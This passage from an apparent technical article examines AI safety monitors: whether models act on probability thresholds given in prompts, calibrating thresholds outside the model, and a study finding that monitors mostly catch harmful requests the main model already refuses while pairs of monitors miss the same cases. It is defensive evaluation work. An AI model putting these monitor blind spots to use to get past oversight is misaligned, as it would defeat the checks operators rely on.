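The models' poor sense of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. When the prompt supplied the probability that an answer was correct, these 12 models' choices still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold in this simpler test. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. Fine-tuning one model on two thresholds didn't solve the problem, since the model then answered fewer questions at an untrained threshold of 0.3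 than at 0.5.

Larger models may do better. Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Models can also respond strongly to less precise instructions, as GPT-5 did when a prompt called one answer high-risk. But the evidence doesn't support relying on a number in the prompt to produce the corresponding threshold.

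Applying the threshold outside the model works more predictably. Moon asked the models in a new conversation whether their answers were correct, recalibrated the token probability of "correct" on labeled questions, and kept the answers whose recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold t. This method kept 46% of answers at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It scored clearly better than the prompt with the extra line at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

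An external threshold also depends on its calibration data. When Moon calibrated the external threshold at 0.75 on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less well-known subjects, it scored worse than always abstaining. With the sets swapped, it was merely cautious.

A safety monitor could behave differently from these models, but an operator can check by running it on the same cases with two prompts that differ only in the number. If the monitor blocks nearly the same share of cases under "above 5%" and "above 50%", or blocks some cases only under the 50% prompt, the number isn't working as a threshold. The operator should then take a score from the monitor and set the threshold in software. If the monitor returns only verdicts, the remaining option is to test several prompts on labeled cases, as Jawad and colleagues did.

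### Which harmful cases does the monitor catch?

The costs at the start of this section treat every harmful case alike, but a miss matters less if the main model would have refused the request anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests, with each threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The monitors caught a larger share of the requests that the main model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4 depending on the monitor and the set of requests. Most of the monitors still had an AUC above 0.85.

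This can change the best action. Suppose the main model would refuse 80% of the harmful requests in the earlier example, and the monitor returns "block" for 65% of those and 40% of the harmful requests the model would answer. The monitor's overall rate is still 60%. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the chance that a "block" case is a harmful request the main model would answer is 0.26%, rather than 2.0%. That is below the 1.2% line, so the operator should let even the "block" cases through, or find a monitor that does better on the harmful requests the main model would answer.

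Combining monitors doesn't necessarily help, because they tend to miss the same requests. Karne held pairs of monitors to a shared 1% false-alarm limit and flagged a request if either monitor flagged it. No pair beat the best single monitor. A second model in an escalation system may have the same weakness as the first. Additional training worked better, raising one guard's recall on answered requests from 24% to 89%.

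An operator can measure the difference by running the main model on the labeled harmful requests and computing the monitor's hit rate separately for the requests the model answers. The likelihood ratios for choosing actions should come from those answered requests. The operator has to repeat the measurement after each update to the main model, because an update can change which requests the model answers even if the monitor and the traffic stay the same.
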